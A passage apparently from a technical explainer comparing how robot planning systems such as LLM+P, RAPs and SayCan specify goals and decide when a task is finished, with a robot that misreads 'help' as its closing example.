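| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Instruction, as the upper model interprets it | Upper model for subtasks, controller for the next few seconds | Upper model |

Changing a single component gives the clearest result in LLM+P, because the planner searches for steps that lead to whatever state the goal formula describes. But once the robot has started, the system doesn't check whether the room matches the formula unless an engineer adds that step.

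RAPs have the opposite strength. The success clause determines when the robot may stop, but doesn't direct where it goes. If a programmer changed the docking RAP's success clause to require that the robot be at the charger, and left the methods alone, the robot would still dock at the site. The new clause would be false, so the interpreter would presumably try again until it gave up. To send the robot somewhere else, the programmer would have to rewrite the methods.

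In SayCan, editing the instruction changes both the steps and, through the language model, the point at which the robot stops. Giving the robot a new task is therefore much easier than with RAPs. But if the model misinterprets the request, the same misinterpretation is likely to affect the decision to stop. A robot that takes "help" to mean a new drink will deliver the drink, choose "done", and leave the spill on the table.
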